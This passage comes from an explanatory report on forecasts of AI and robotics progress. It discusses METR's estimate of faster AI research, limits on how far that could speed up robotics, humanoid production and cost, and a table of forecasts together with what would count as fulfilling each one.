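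The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but its reputation depends on a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, and it publishes proposals for regulation that look more urgent if the scenario is right. The panel's median forecast may instead lag behind progress in AI, because its members cover many fields and most can't follow every new result. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that something like general intelligence might be five to ten years away, which falls between the two forecasts.

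### Whether AI that does research would bring robots sooner

If AI research is speeding up, robot forecasts based on its usual pace could give dates that are too late. On this argument, AI speeds up AI research, the research makes robots more skilful, and manufacturers then build those robots in large numbers.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on a combined score from many tests before October 2025, and about 29 points a year since. METR estimates that progress is now 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

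METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But METR stressed that the 80% is very uncertain, and the public report leaves out the evidence for its view that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. The combined score also consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers. When Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new training method, their methods fell far short of the human one.

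The second step is weaker because robotics research includes work that has to happen in the physical world. Suppose AI makes a fraction f of a project s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If programming and analysis take 40% of the time in a robotics project and AI does them ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if they took no time, the speedup would be less than 1.7 times, because people would still have to record demonstrations and test robots.

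AI could help much more by reducing the physical work needed. If better learning methods also halved the time spent on demonstrations and tests, the same project would go nearly three times as fast. There is some reason to expect this, since π0.7 learned new chores from spoken coaching, and children learn to use their hands with far less experience than robots get. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says future progress depends on high-quality data and combining it with foundation models, simulation and a better understanding of the physical world. AI researchers could do most of that work without using a robot. They would be less help if Brooks is right that robots mainly lack a sense of touch, because engineers would first have to build better sensors and collect new data with them.

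A software update could give existing robots a sudden gain in skill overnight, but few robots exist to receive it. Manufacturers have probably made fewer than 100,000 humanoids since the start of 2025, many with hands too crude for housework. If manufacturers doubled their output every year from 50,000 in 2026, the total number built would pass five million in 2032. If AI helped them triple it every year instead, they would reach that total in 2030.

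Carmakers build complicated machines by the tens of millions because demand is clear, but they have suppliers for every part, and a new plant usually takes years to build. Deloitte reports that annual sales of industrial robots have stayed at about 500,000 since 2021 and suggests that growth might accelerate around 2030. Cost is also an obstacle. Daniela Rus of MIT says in the World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026) that she could supply a robot that washes dishes or folds clothes, but it might cost half a million dollars. Mass production would lower the price, but manufacturers need buyers before they can invest in it.

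METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) notes that experts who have considered automated AI research disagree about whether it would transform the economy. For robots, the case for a large effect is strongest for first demonstrations, which need one good model and a few machines, and much weaker for widespread use.

### What would count as fulfilment

The forecasts differ greatly in how easily an outsider could score them.

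| Application | Forecast | Source | Date made | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030 | Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | 2025 | Trips in vehicles at SAE Level 4 or above |
| Household robot | Median 2034 | Expert panel, reported by Imnovation | 2026 | Coffee in three unfamiliar homes, no mistakes |
| Appendectomy | Between 2034 and 2040 | Expert panel, reported by Imnovation | 2026 | A successful operation without human intervention |
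| Any surgery or procedure | Median July 2032 | Metaculus | June 2025 | The first fully autonomous case on a person |
| Factory humanoids with touch | Two to five years | IEEE experts, reported by 虎嗅网 | July 2026 | Broad commercial adoption |
| Robot hands | Far below human hands beyond 2036 | Brooks | January 2026 | No agreed measure |
| Most non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that a system meets the definition |
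| AI research | Probably 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best people without AI |

Even a carefully written question can resolve long after the event. Mayland told Reynolds that the panel's Millennium Prize question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which requires a solution to have been published for at least two years. The 2026 proofs therefore can't formally count before 2028.

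The AI Futures Project's forecast is hard to check because a company could reach the milestone in private. Even its managers might not know, since few would dismiss all their researchers to find out. The robotaxi forecast is easier to check. If the share of trips in 2027 is closer to 2% than to 7%, the experts' figure for 2030 will probably be too high as well, unless growth then speeds up.
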